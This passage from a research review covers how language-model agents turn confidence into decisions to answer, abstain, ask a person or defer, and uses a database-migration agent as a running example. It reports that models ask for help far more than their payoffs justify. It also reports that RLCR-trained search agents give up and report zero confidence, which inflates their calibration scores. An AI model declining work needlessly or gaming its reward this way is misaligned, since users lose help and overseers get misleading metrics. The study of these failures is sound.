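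Higher penalties changed neither the abstention rate nor the average stated confidence by much. On HLE with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models chose the action implied by their stated confidence only 12 to 62 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51 percent, far below the level that justifies answering at such penalties, but its decisions matched its confidence only 19 percent of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

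Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold in software to each model's stated confidence, which improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0. But no model scored above 0 on HLE at these penalties, so always abstaining would have been at least as good. The models' stated confidence was far too high, with expected calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. The software blocked most of the bad answers, but the answers it let through still lost points on average.

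Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, and measured confidence from the token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, mainly those on which its confidence had been low. Each rise of 0.1 in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Once they took confidence into account, a question's difficulty explained little about whether the model abstained.

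To test whether confidence affects abstention or only correlates with it, the researchers also changed the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time when its activations were shifted most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent when they were shifted most strongly towards high confidence.

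Their statistical analysis attributed 67 percent of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26 percent to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. But they selected the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstain option, so the difference in activations may partly represent a tendency to abstain. The experiment shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the signal is the model's belief that its answer is right.

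Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it applied the threshold inaccurately. According to a formula fitted to its behavior, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 80 percent and the threshold was only 46 percent. By the same formula, a threshold of 90 percent would make it abstain more than half the time even when it was completely confident. A database agent that behaved this way would rarely cause an outage, but it would ask about many changes that it could safely run.

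### Which cases, and how many

The two studies can both be right. Confidence can predict when a model abstains only if the model sometimes does. Kumaran and colleagues used models and prompts that produced abstentions. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions. When their threshold prompt produced few abstentions in Gemma, they wrote 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100 percent. Wang and colleagues compared penalties under prompts that rarely led to abstention.

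The prompts also required different reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty from which the model had to work out the threshold. Experiments in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this step is hard. The researchers gave seven open-weight models numerical problems without any knowledge questions. The models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5 percent of the time. But when given figures for their own accuracy, an expert's accuracy and the score penalty for consulting the expert, they chose the action with the higher expected score only 58.5 to 69.0 percent of the time. Always choosing the same action would have been right half the time. When given both expected scores, the models chose correctly 83.4 to 99.7 percent of the time.

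Supplying the calculation only partly solves the problem, because it can make models less accurate at the task itself. In an experiment by You, Jia and colleagues, adding a table of expected scores to real science questions lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect.

In the main experiment, the seven models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fixed fee and waiting cost. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert would score at most −0.5. Asking was therefore worse than giving a wrong answer, and the model could rule it out without estimating its own confidence. The models still asked in 20.8 to 94.1 percent of cases.

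Other changes in the payoffs had equally odd effects. Introducing a penalty of 0.1 for waiting made four of the models ask 12 to 14 percentage points more often. When consultation was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, depending on the model, but the actual change was between −4 and +6 points. In a broader test of 46 models, including commercial ones such as GPT-6 Sol, 16 clearly asked more than half the time even at the highest penalty for waiting.

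In the main experiment, all seven models nevertheless asked more often when they were less confident, as expected, after adjusting for the 54 combinations of terms. This agrees with both earlier studies if a model's confidence mainly affects which cases it declines, while its habits and the wording of the prompt mainly affect how many it declines. The threshold prompts of Kumaran and colleagues show that a direct instruction can change that number, though not accurately.

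### When the payoffs change the stated confidence

Another apparent conflict is over whether stated confidence changes with the stakes. Average stated confidence hardly moved when Wang and colleagues raised the penalty, but Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found that individual estimates moved a great deal once a prompt mentioned payoffs. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets as short descriptions. In one, a student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropout is above about 0.09.

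Researchers tested six models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. They first gave each model the evidence and asked for the probability five times, without mentioning actions or costs, and averaged the replies. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence with the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. After they adjusted for random variation between samples, the probabilities in short answers differed from the first estimates by 0.16 to 0.24.

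The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Yamin and colleagues compared the same case with and without payoffs and counted changes in either direction. Wang and colleagues compared averages across prompts that already contained a penalty, where rises on some questions could cancel falls on others. In a related result, Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence measured after stating a threshold already reflected the decision to answer or abstain. A developer who wants an estimate that does not depend on the payoffs should therefore ask for it in a separate prompt that leaves them out.

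When the models gave short answers, between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same response. Three of the larger models had error rates of only 5 to 8 percent when they reasoned step by step, so better models or more reasoning may fix some of the problem.

### Training decisions to follow beliefs

Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on examples that paired its own original probability with the action that probability implied. Some models learned to give a short answer and others to write out the payoff calculation. When they wrote out the calculation, the same three larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2 percent of the cases described in a familiar way. The training also carried over well to new subjects. For five of the six models that gave short answers, the error rate on unfamiliar subjects was within 3 percentage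 points of the rate on familiar ones.

The models had more trouble with new ways of describing the payoffs. When training had left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, the short-answer models contradicted their own probabilities in 16 to 43 percent of decisions. A database agent trained on points and penalties might therefore fail to apply the same threshold when a ticket describes the cost of an outage in lost revenue.

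The training examples contained the models' own probabilities, not the true outcomes, so training on them made the models act more consistently with those probabilities without making the probabilities more accurate. An overconfident database agent could follow its beliefs perfectly and still lose points on the changes it runs. RLEC's reward, by contrast, depends on whether answers are right.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models can identify when a decision cannot yet be made. In half the cases, they withheld one or both costs and substituted an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. Before training, models that gave short answers identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11 to 43 percent of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85 and 99.7 percent. But models trained to both check for missing costs and make the decision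 in a short answer still misapplied the costs in 12 to 27 percent of the cases that included both costs. Using a separate model for each task gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models, between 88 and 99 percent.

You, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned three models to compare the value of answering with the value of asking. The models' regret, the expected points lost by choosing the worse action, fell by 59 to 87 percent, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. But the models also became less consistent. Among groups of three conditions where asking had the same expected score, the share with differing decisions rose from 5–10 percent to 11–31 percent.

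Part of this rise may be a side effect of learning to respond to the terms, because a model that always asks is perfectly consistent. Two control models, trained with a constant waiting cost or with mismatched terms, gave differing decisions in under 1 percent of groups but showed little sign of a useful threshold. The inconsistency could still matter to a database team, because the agent's decision to run a change might depend on whether the prompt described a cost as a fee or a delay, even if the total were the same.

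In another test, eight models could answer trivia questions themselves or use the answer of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64 percent of the time. With both sets of answers held fixed, a rule applied in software earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. The gain was slightly larger, 0.185 to 0.276 points, when the rule used each model's overall accuracy instead of a separate confidence for each question. In this test, the whole gain came from comparing average payoffs correctly, and the per-question confidence estimates added nothing.

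## Which event an agent's confidence should predict

A model that answers a single question has one obvious event to predict, whether the answer is right, but an agent that works over many steps has at least three. Suppose the database agent has to split a customer table in two. It makes a backup, creates the new tables, copies the rows, redirects the application and deletes the old table. Its confidence could refer to any of the events listed below.

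| Event | Decision it informs | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| This step is correct | Whether to run this command or have a person check it | Often at once, but only against the step's own goal |
| The final answer is correct | Whether to accept the finished work | Once the work is finished |
| The whole task will succeed, given the history so far | Whether to let the agent continue, hand the task over or stop | When the run ends |

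A developer who uses the wrong event can lose points even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a migration takes ten steps, each with a 0.95 chance of being correct, and a single error ruins it. A gate that requires a confidence of 0.9 in each step would let every command through. If the errors are independent, only about 60 percent of such migrations succeed, so with the usual payoffs applied to the whole migration, the team loses an average of 3 points per migration. A gate that sends commands for review whenever eventual success is less than 90 percent likely would stop too many. It would send a correct backup command to an administrator because something might go wrong an hour later.

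### Why step confidences do not multiply

Multiplying the confidences of an agent's steps does not reliably give the chance that the whole task succeeds, because whether one step is correct can depend on whether another is. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. An agent takes two steps, each correct half the time, and states 0.5 for each, which is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25. But with these same confidences, the task succeeds half the time if both steps are correct when the coin lands heads, and never succeeds if one step needs heads and the other needs tails.

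For two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being correct, and a correlation ρ between them, the chance that both are correct is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the coin example this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. The possible error grows with more steps. If ten steps are each correct 95 percent of the time, all ten are correct in 50 percent of runs if no two errors fall in the same run, and in 95 percent if the errors always occur together. The expected score for the migration can therefore range from −4 to +0.5.

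Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the exact probability that every step is correct if each factor is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct. Those factors are 0.5 and 1 for the shared coin, and 0.5 and 0 for the opposed one. Such probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps in a long task, because few runs get that far without an error.

Lin and colleagues also measured the correlation in ALFWorld, where both models they tested were more likely to get a step right if all the earlier steps had been right. Beyond a few steps, the product of the average success rates therefore understated the share of runs that were still free of errors. In chains of questions with no environment to act on, they found a correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was small. Because positive correlation makes the product too low, if an agent's multiplied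 confidences come out far too high, the more likely cause is that it overstates its confidence in the individual steps.

All of this assumes that a wrong step ruins the task. When an agent can repair its mistakes, the link between steps and outcome is even weaker.

Lin and colleagues consider another definition, which counts a step as correct only if the task can still succeed after it. When the two steps need opposite sides of the coin, the opening step is never correct under this definition, because even meeting its own goal guarantees a later failure. A calibrated agent would report 0 for it, which is also the true chance of success. For steps that share a coin, multiplying the two confidences, 0.5 × 0.5, would still give too low a number. But multiplying is now unnecessary, because the last step is correct exactly when the task succeeds.

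However, nobody can observe whether success is still possible. After the agent copies the rows, an administrator can check that the row counts match, but not whether some sequence of later commands would lead to a working system. One can approximate this by returning to the same state many times, letting the agent finish from there and counting the successes. Math-Shepherd uses this method to label the steps of mathematical solutions. Repeated attempts are easy for a written solution, but a migration needs a fresh copy of the database for each one. The method also estimates the probability of eventual success, meaning how often this agent succeeds from that state, rather than whether success is possible.

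### Calibration at each point in a run

A developer can instead ask the agent at every step for the probability of eventual success, and compare each report with the final outcome. Lin and colleagues argue that these reports should be calibrated separately at each step. If an agent is underconfident early and overconfident late, the errors can cancel when the developer pools all the steps.

This pattern appeared when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for passages, with at most six steps per question. It answered 66 percent correctly, and its calibration error over all 954 steps was 0.125. At the first step, the model's average estimate was 17 percentage points below its success rate. The estimate then rose steadily relative to the success rate, and by the sixth step it was 32 points too high. An order-preserving correction fitted to all the steps together reduced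 the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Late overconfidence is the most dangerous kind for a migration that ends by deleting the old table. A separate correction for each step might fix it, but only 15 of the 300 runs reached the sixth step, too few to fit one reliably.

A simple statistical rule that used only the number of steps already taken was a strong baseline, with a calibration error of 0.046. It ranked runs slightly worse than the model's own estimates (AUROC of 0.562 against 0.591), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the test was repeated with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates had a Brier score 0.054 worse than the rule's, and this difference remained significant after the correction.

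Such comparisons can also go wrong if the rule uses the total length of the run. The agent succeeded on 77 percent of questions that took three steps, but only 13 percent of those that reached the six-step limit. Total length therefore predicts success well, but it isn't available to a gate in the middle of a run.

### Training step confidence on the final outcome

Hathidara trained agents to make this forecast. At every step, the agent writes an action and its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. Once the attempt ends, every step in it gets the same label Y, which is 1 if the task ended solved and 0 otherwise. The reward for a stated confidence c is

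1 − (c − Y)²,

which is the Brier score turned into a reward. A step with confidence 0.8 earns 0.96 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, however good the step itself was. A good step in a doomed attempt thus gets a low label, but over many attempts the best report is the true probability of success given the history. RLCR rewards confidence in much the same way, except that it uses the correctness of a single answer. The labels need no extra work, because GRPO already makes several attempts at each task.

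In one set of experiments, the agent trained offline on recorded attempts by the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks came from ALFWorld; TextWorld, which generates text adventure games; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the AUROC of several signals, where a step counts as a success if the attempt it belongs to succeeded.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
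| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Spread of the untrained model's token probabilities | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with the effect of step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training clearly made the stated confidence more informative. After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before. But this comparison exaggerates the gain, because the untrained model often left out its confidence and Hathidara counted each missing number as 0.5. When the untrained model did state a confidence, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. A developer with access to the untrained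 model's token probabilities could also have gotten a better ranking in ALFWorld without any training.

The rule that uses only step number and output length beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Failed attempts tend to run until the step limit, while successful ones stop early, so a late step probably belongs to a failed attempt. In live ALFWorld tests, the untrained agent succeeded in 20 percent of attempts, but only 6 percent of its steps belonged to those attempts. The last row of the table shows that the trained confidence still contained information beyond step number and output length. The same calculation for the untrained confidence gave values close to chance.

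Hathidara also compared six forms of the confidence reward in WebShop: three strictly proper scoring rules, the absolute difference, a reward for ranking alone, and one based on a decision to commit when success is more likely than not. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.820 to 0.882 with overlapping margins of error, while training without a confidence reward gave 0.559. This suggests that having some reward for confidence matters more than its formula. But AUROC measures only ranking, so it cannot show the exaggeration that the absolute difference encourages. The comparison also did not measure how many points training with the decision-based reward would earn at that reward's threshold of 0.5, which is the reason a developer would choose it.

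The training algorithm seemed to matter more. Replacing GRPO with RLOO while keeping the same reward raised AUROC from 0.613 to 0.801 in one pair of runs and from 0.676 to 0.876 in another. RLOO is a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

### A low calibration error and little information

In further experiments, the agent trained online on its own attempts in ALFWorld. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, and ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent solved about as many tasks as before.

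Most of this fall came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to the 6 percent of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Always stating the success rate would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version. The trained agents' Brier scores were in the same range. In the first three steps, the trained agents did slightly better than a constant confidence would have, with Brier scores between 0.137 and 0.157 compared with roughly 0.15 to 0.16.

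The ranking of these early steps also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. An agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.708. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. That is a gain for an agent that solves one task in five, but it is still too low for a team with a threshold of 0.9 to let the agent act.

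None of the four versions used the Brier reward alone. Two of them added a bonus of 0.4c(1 − c), which is largest at a confidence of 0.5, to stop the agent from always reporting 0 or 1. The bonus makes the reward improper. When it is added to the plain Brier reward, the best report for a true probability p is (p + 0.2)/1.4 rather than p. At the success rate in these tests, the formula gives an average report of about 0.18, and the agent's actual average was 0.16. The bonus is harmless for ranking, but it can make the reports unusable at face value. An agent that followed the reward perfectly would report 0.86 for a certain success, so a gate at 0.9 would never let it act. A developer could compensate by lowering the gate to 0.79, which is the best report when p is 0.9.

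### Task difficulty, depth and foresight

An agent's confidence can rank steps well for three reasons. The agent may recognize that a task is easy, its confidence may reflect how many steps have passed, or it may detect that this attempt is going well. Hathidara separates these reasons by changing which steps to compare. Replacing every confidence with the average for its task leaves only the differences in difficulty between tasks. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty. If the compared steps also have the same step number, only the agent's sense of how the attempt is going can explain the ranking.

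On this analysis, the ALFWorld agent mainly learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail. Before training, its default report at the first step was 0.5 for every task, and it could sort tasks by likely success only after seeing how the environment responded. After training, the AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when confidence was averaged over the first three steps, using it to choose which half of the tasks to attempt worked no better than before training.

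The agent did not detectably learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In the first three steps, the AUROC for this comparison was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. The before-and-after comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, the same measure rose by 0.07 on tasks that allowed a direct comparison, but Hathidara could not tell whether the confidence reward or better formatting caused the rise.

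The database team could use such an agent's confidence to decide at the start which migrations to give to a person. It would be less useful for noticing that a routine migration had begun to go wrong. One explanation is that when all the training attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step, which teaches the agent about the task but nothing about differences between attempts. Hathidara suggests that training signals should contrast attempts at the same task.

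The study doesn't show whether eventual success is a better target than step correctness, because it included no comparison agent trained on step correctness. The results also come from small models in text games, with a single online training run for each version. A 14-billion-parameter model improved too, but the gain was within the margin of error.

### Confidence in the final answer

When an agent looks things up and reports back, its confidence should usually predict whether its final answer is correct. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how tools affect this confidence by comparing Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning to use the tool. The table gives its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

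| | No tool | Tool through the prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search: Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Web search: HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Running code: AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Running code: MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less so. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search returns results whether or not they answer the question, and the agent may treat the search itself as evidence that it is right. By the same reasoning, a database agent that tests a migration on a copy should be better calibrated than one that only reads the documentation. The experiment doesn't isolate feedback as the cause, however, because the search questions were factual and the code questions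 were mathematical. Even after training with code, the model's confidence in its wrong answers averaged almost 0.9.

The researchers then used several rewards to train search agents to report whether their final answer was correct. These are the results for the same model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
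|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 43.1 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR with a third of the Brier penalty | 44.5 | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR gave by far the best confidence but halved the accuracy, whereas Damani and colleagues had seen almost no loss of accuracy when they trained a larger model without search. Xuan and colleagues point out that under RLCR, a right answer with a confidence of 0 gets no more reward than a wrong one with the same confidence. If an agent attempts a question with a chance p of success and reports that chance honestly, its expected reward is p². At p = 0.1 that is 0.01, hardly more than the 0 it gets for giving up. An agent that gives up and reports 0 is also perfectly calibrated on those questions, which makes its ECE and AUROC look better. RLCR did make a 7-billion-parameter model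 more accurate on Natural Questions, but the model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 40.7 to 24.4 percent.

The margin-separated reward, which the researchers designed to avoid this, gives at least 1 point for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. If its two confidence terms have equal weight, it is RLCR with an extra point for each right answer, so an agent still does best by reporting the true probability. The reward preserved accuracy in most tests, but an ECE of 0.30 is too high for a decision with a threshold of 0.9. A similar reward helped the agents that run code, and again the result depended on difficulty. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

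A confidence reported with the agent's final answer comes too late to stop a harmful command the agent ran earlier. A final confidence is enough if the agent works on a copy of the database and someone decides at the end whether to apply the result to the live one.

### Estimating success from the record of a run

For that final decision, a separate model can, without training, read the record of the run and estimate whether the task succeeded. King and colleagues do this with Confidence Reasoning Graphs, the method mentioned earlier that multiplies the probabilities of smaller claims. For a software repair, the claims might be that the reported bug is gone and that the change introduced no new defects. Before rating the claims, a model attaches evidence from the record to each one, including notes on what the agent never checked.

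This is again a product of probabilities, and it requires the claims to be independent given the record. King and colleagues treat this independence as an approximation, and their checks found violations. Unlike a product of step confidences, it does not require every step to have been correct, so a mistake that the agent later repaired need not lower the confidence in any claim about the result.

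Asking Qwen-3.8 27B for one overall probability gave a calibration error of 0.18 for software repairs. With the same model as the estimator, the method reduced the error to 0.09. The error fell from 0.49 to 0.13 for business workflows, and from 0.41 to 0.11 for long tasks that require specialized skills. The agents ran on much stronger models than those in the training experiments. Each estimate cost between 4 and 7 cents.

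Breaking the claim down was not enough by itself. The error on development data was 0.35 when the model saw all the claims and evidence but gave a single overall number, and 0.10 when it rated each claim separately and the method multiplied the ratings. Multiplication may explain part of this difference because it lowers ratings that are too high. Five claims rated 0.95, for example, give a product of 0.77. It probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because King and colleagues report that the advantage remained after a standard correction for overconfidence.

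The method did not consistently improve ranking. On software repairs, its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.66 for the single overall probability. On repairs that Claude Opus 4.7 made in the Claude Code framework, the calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.64 to 0.54. A database team that used these estimates would less often accept a bad migration out of misplaced confidence, but the estimates would do little to identify which of the remaining migrations were safe.

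## From the probability of failure to the value of intervening

The main argument against giving a decision-maker only a success probability is that it doesn't show whether intervening would lead to a better outcome. Even if an agent could report the exact probability that its task will succeed, its team would know only the risk of letting it continue. A person who takes over might be just as likely to fail, and a warning might cause an agent that was about to finish correctly to make a mistake.

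The missing quantity is the intervention advantage, mentioned earlier. For an intervention i after a history h, Lin and colleagues define it as

A(h) = E[U | do(i), h] − E[U | continue, h].

Here U is the utility of the whole task, including any loss from intervening, and do(i) means that someone imposes the intervention i, as in an experiment. Averages from past interventions can mislead, because people tend to step in when a run is already going badly, which makes their help look less effective than it is.

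### Two runs with the same risk

Suppose one agent is searching old backups for a deleted log file, and another is partway through a database migration. Each has a 30 percent chance of failing, and asking an administrator for help carries a penalty of 0.05 points. If the search fails, it will be because no backup contains the log, so the administrator couldn't help, and nobody loses anything further. If the migration fails, the team loses 9 points, but the administrator's help would raise the chance of success to 95 percent.

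| | Log search | Migration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the agent continues | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of failure with help | 30% | 5% |
| Payoff from success and failure | 1 and 0 | 1 and −9 |
| Expected payoff from continuing | 0.70 | −2.00 |
| Expected payoff from asking for help | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Intervention advantage | −0.05 | 2.45 |

A gate that sees only the 30 percent has to treat the two runs alike. More generally, if success pays 1, failure loses k points, and help raises the chance of success from p to q at a cost of c, the advantage is

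(1 + k)(q − p) − c.

For the migration, this is 10 × 0.25 − 0.05 = 2.45. The stakes multiply the improvement, so help that changes nothing isn't worth asking for however bad the failure would be, though a bad failure may be a reason to stop. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) describes two cases with the same risk score. A handoff can rescue only one of them, so the best action is to intervene in that case and quit in the other. If the administrator could not improve the migration, the team should abandon it for 0 points instead of continuing at −2.

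When k, q and c are the same in every case, the advantage depends only on p, and a threshold on the success probability gives the best decisions. Chow's rule covers this situation, since it gives every rejection the same penalty. The argument against a single probability applies when help is more useful in some cases than in others, or when some failures do more harm.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer, as described earlier, compares the system's expected loss with the helper's, plus a penalty for asking. Two cases with the same confidence can need different decisions, because the helper may be better at one than at the other. Suppose the database agent has a 0.85 chance of being right on each of two changes, one to the billing tables and one to an old data warehouse. The administrator gets 95 percent of billing changes right but only 60 percent of warehouse changes. With a delay penalty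 of 0.2, asking her is worth 0.3 points for billing and −3.2 for the warehouse. Running either change without asking is worth −0.5, so the agent should ask about the billing change and neither run nor ask about the warehouse change.

Training on the Brier score cannot teach the agent this difference. The score depends on the agent's forecast and not on anything about the administrator, so the agent scores best by stating 0.85 for both changes. Any loss that measures only the system's own accuracy or confidence has the same limitation. A model that cannot become good at everything should concentrate on cases that its helper handles badly, but such a loss does not favor those cases.

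Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use a training loss that includes the expert's decisions and requires only samples of them. The loss is consistent, meaning that a sufficiently flexible model trained on enough data will learn the best rule. It generalizes cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer.

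In its simplest form, the model divides its probability among the possible answers and one extra option, "defer". The loss adds a second logarithm, for the probability of deferring, whenever the expert was right. If the answers have true probabilities η₁, η₂ and so on, and the expert is right with probability e, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to η₁, η₂, … and e. Deferring therefore gets the most probability exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. If the best answer is right 85 percent of the time and the expert 95 percent, the best answer gets 0.44 and deferring gets 0.49. With the expert who is right 60 percent of the time, they get 0.53 and 0.38. This form counts all errors equally and doesn't penalize deferring, so the database team would need to add its payoffs.

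### The value of information

Sometimes the agent can reduce its uncertainty without handing over the task. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best decision made with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision made without it.

Suppose the agent can rehearse a change on a copy of the database. Every right change passes the rehearsal, but so do half of the wrong ones. Of 100 changes with a 0.85 chance of being right, on average 85 right ones and 7.5 wrong ones pass. Running those earns 17.5 points. Without the rehearsal, the agent would have asked about all 100 and earned 0, so the rehearsal is worth 0.175 points per change. At a chance of 0.95 the agent is less uncertain, but the rehearsal is worth more, 0.225 points, because the agent would otherwise run every change, and the rehearsal stops half of the wrong ones. The value peaks at 0.45 points when the chance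 is 0.9. At 0.5 it is zero, because the agent should not run the change even after it passes.

Low confidence also does not show what information would help. Lin and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in a request, which calls for a clarifying question, from missing knowledge, which calls for looking something up or deferring. An agent may report 0.85 because the ticket does not specify which of two customer tables to change, or because the agent does not know whether the command will lock the table. Only the person who wrote the ticket can resolve the ambiguity, but the agent might find out about locking from a manual.

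Some methods calculate the value of a question directly. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy by Dong and colleagues that keeps a probability for each thing the user might want. The policy generates possible questions, simulates the user's replies, and asks one when its expected gain exceeds a stated penalty for asking.

### Before and after an irreversible step

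Two runs with equal risk can also differ in how much of the damage someone can still undo. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient.

The migration copies customer rows into new tables and then deletes the old one. Suppose that after the copying there is a 15 percent chance that some rows are missing. An administrator could compare the old and new tables and raise the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.99. If using her time subtracts 0.2 points, the advantage of asking her is 1.2 points. After the deletion, the risk is still 15 percent, but she has only the backup made at the start, which lacks every order placed since. If she can then raise the chance of success only to 0.86, the advantage is −0.1 points, so asking is no longer worthwhile even though the agent's confidence has not changed.

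Asking at the start may also be wasteful, since the agent has not yet learned anything about this migration. The best time is often just before an irreversible step, when the agent has the most evidence and the administrator can still act on it.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this timing as an optimal stopping problem, in which waiting brings more evidence but incurs a loss. A junior agent keeps updating its estimated probability of eventual success, and hands over to a stronger model when the expected loss from continuing exceeds that from deferring. Shaikh proves that, if the signals the agent observes satisfy a conditional-independence assumption, the best policy is a threshold on this probability that changes over time. The agent can then decide when to hand over from the probability and the current threshold. But a threshold that depends only on time would be the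 same for two migrations at their fifth step, even if only one had deleted its old table.

### A critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) give the clearest experimental warning against intervening on failure predictions in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a critic, a separate model that watches an agent and predicts failure, on 7,636 steps from question-answering and assistant tasks. They labeled each step with the outcome of its task. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen.

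When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The researchers tried each intervention with and without recalibrating the critic, which made four versions. They allowed at most three interventions per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved without the critic and with the best and worst versions.

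| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotpotQA: GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA: Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA: GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld: GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
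| ALFWorld: MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

In every version, MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than 25 points on HotpotQA and at least 30 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. No version improved any agent on either benchmark, though GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller losses there may be due to chance. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it almost always failed on its own, and Vasudev and colleagues treat even that as only suggestive.

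All the regressions analyzed came from runs in which the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo", but after three interventions it changed the English spelling to Chinese characters. On HotpotQA, the critic often made MiniMax retry until it ran out of steps, and the share of questions MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3 to 46 percent.

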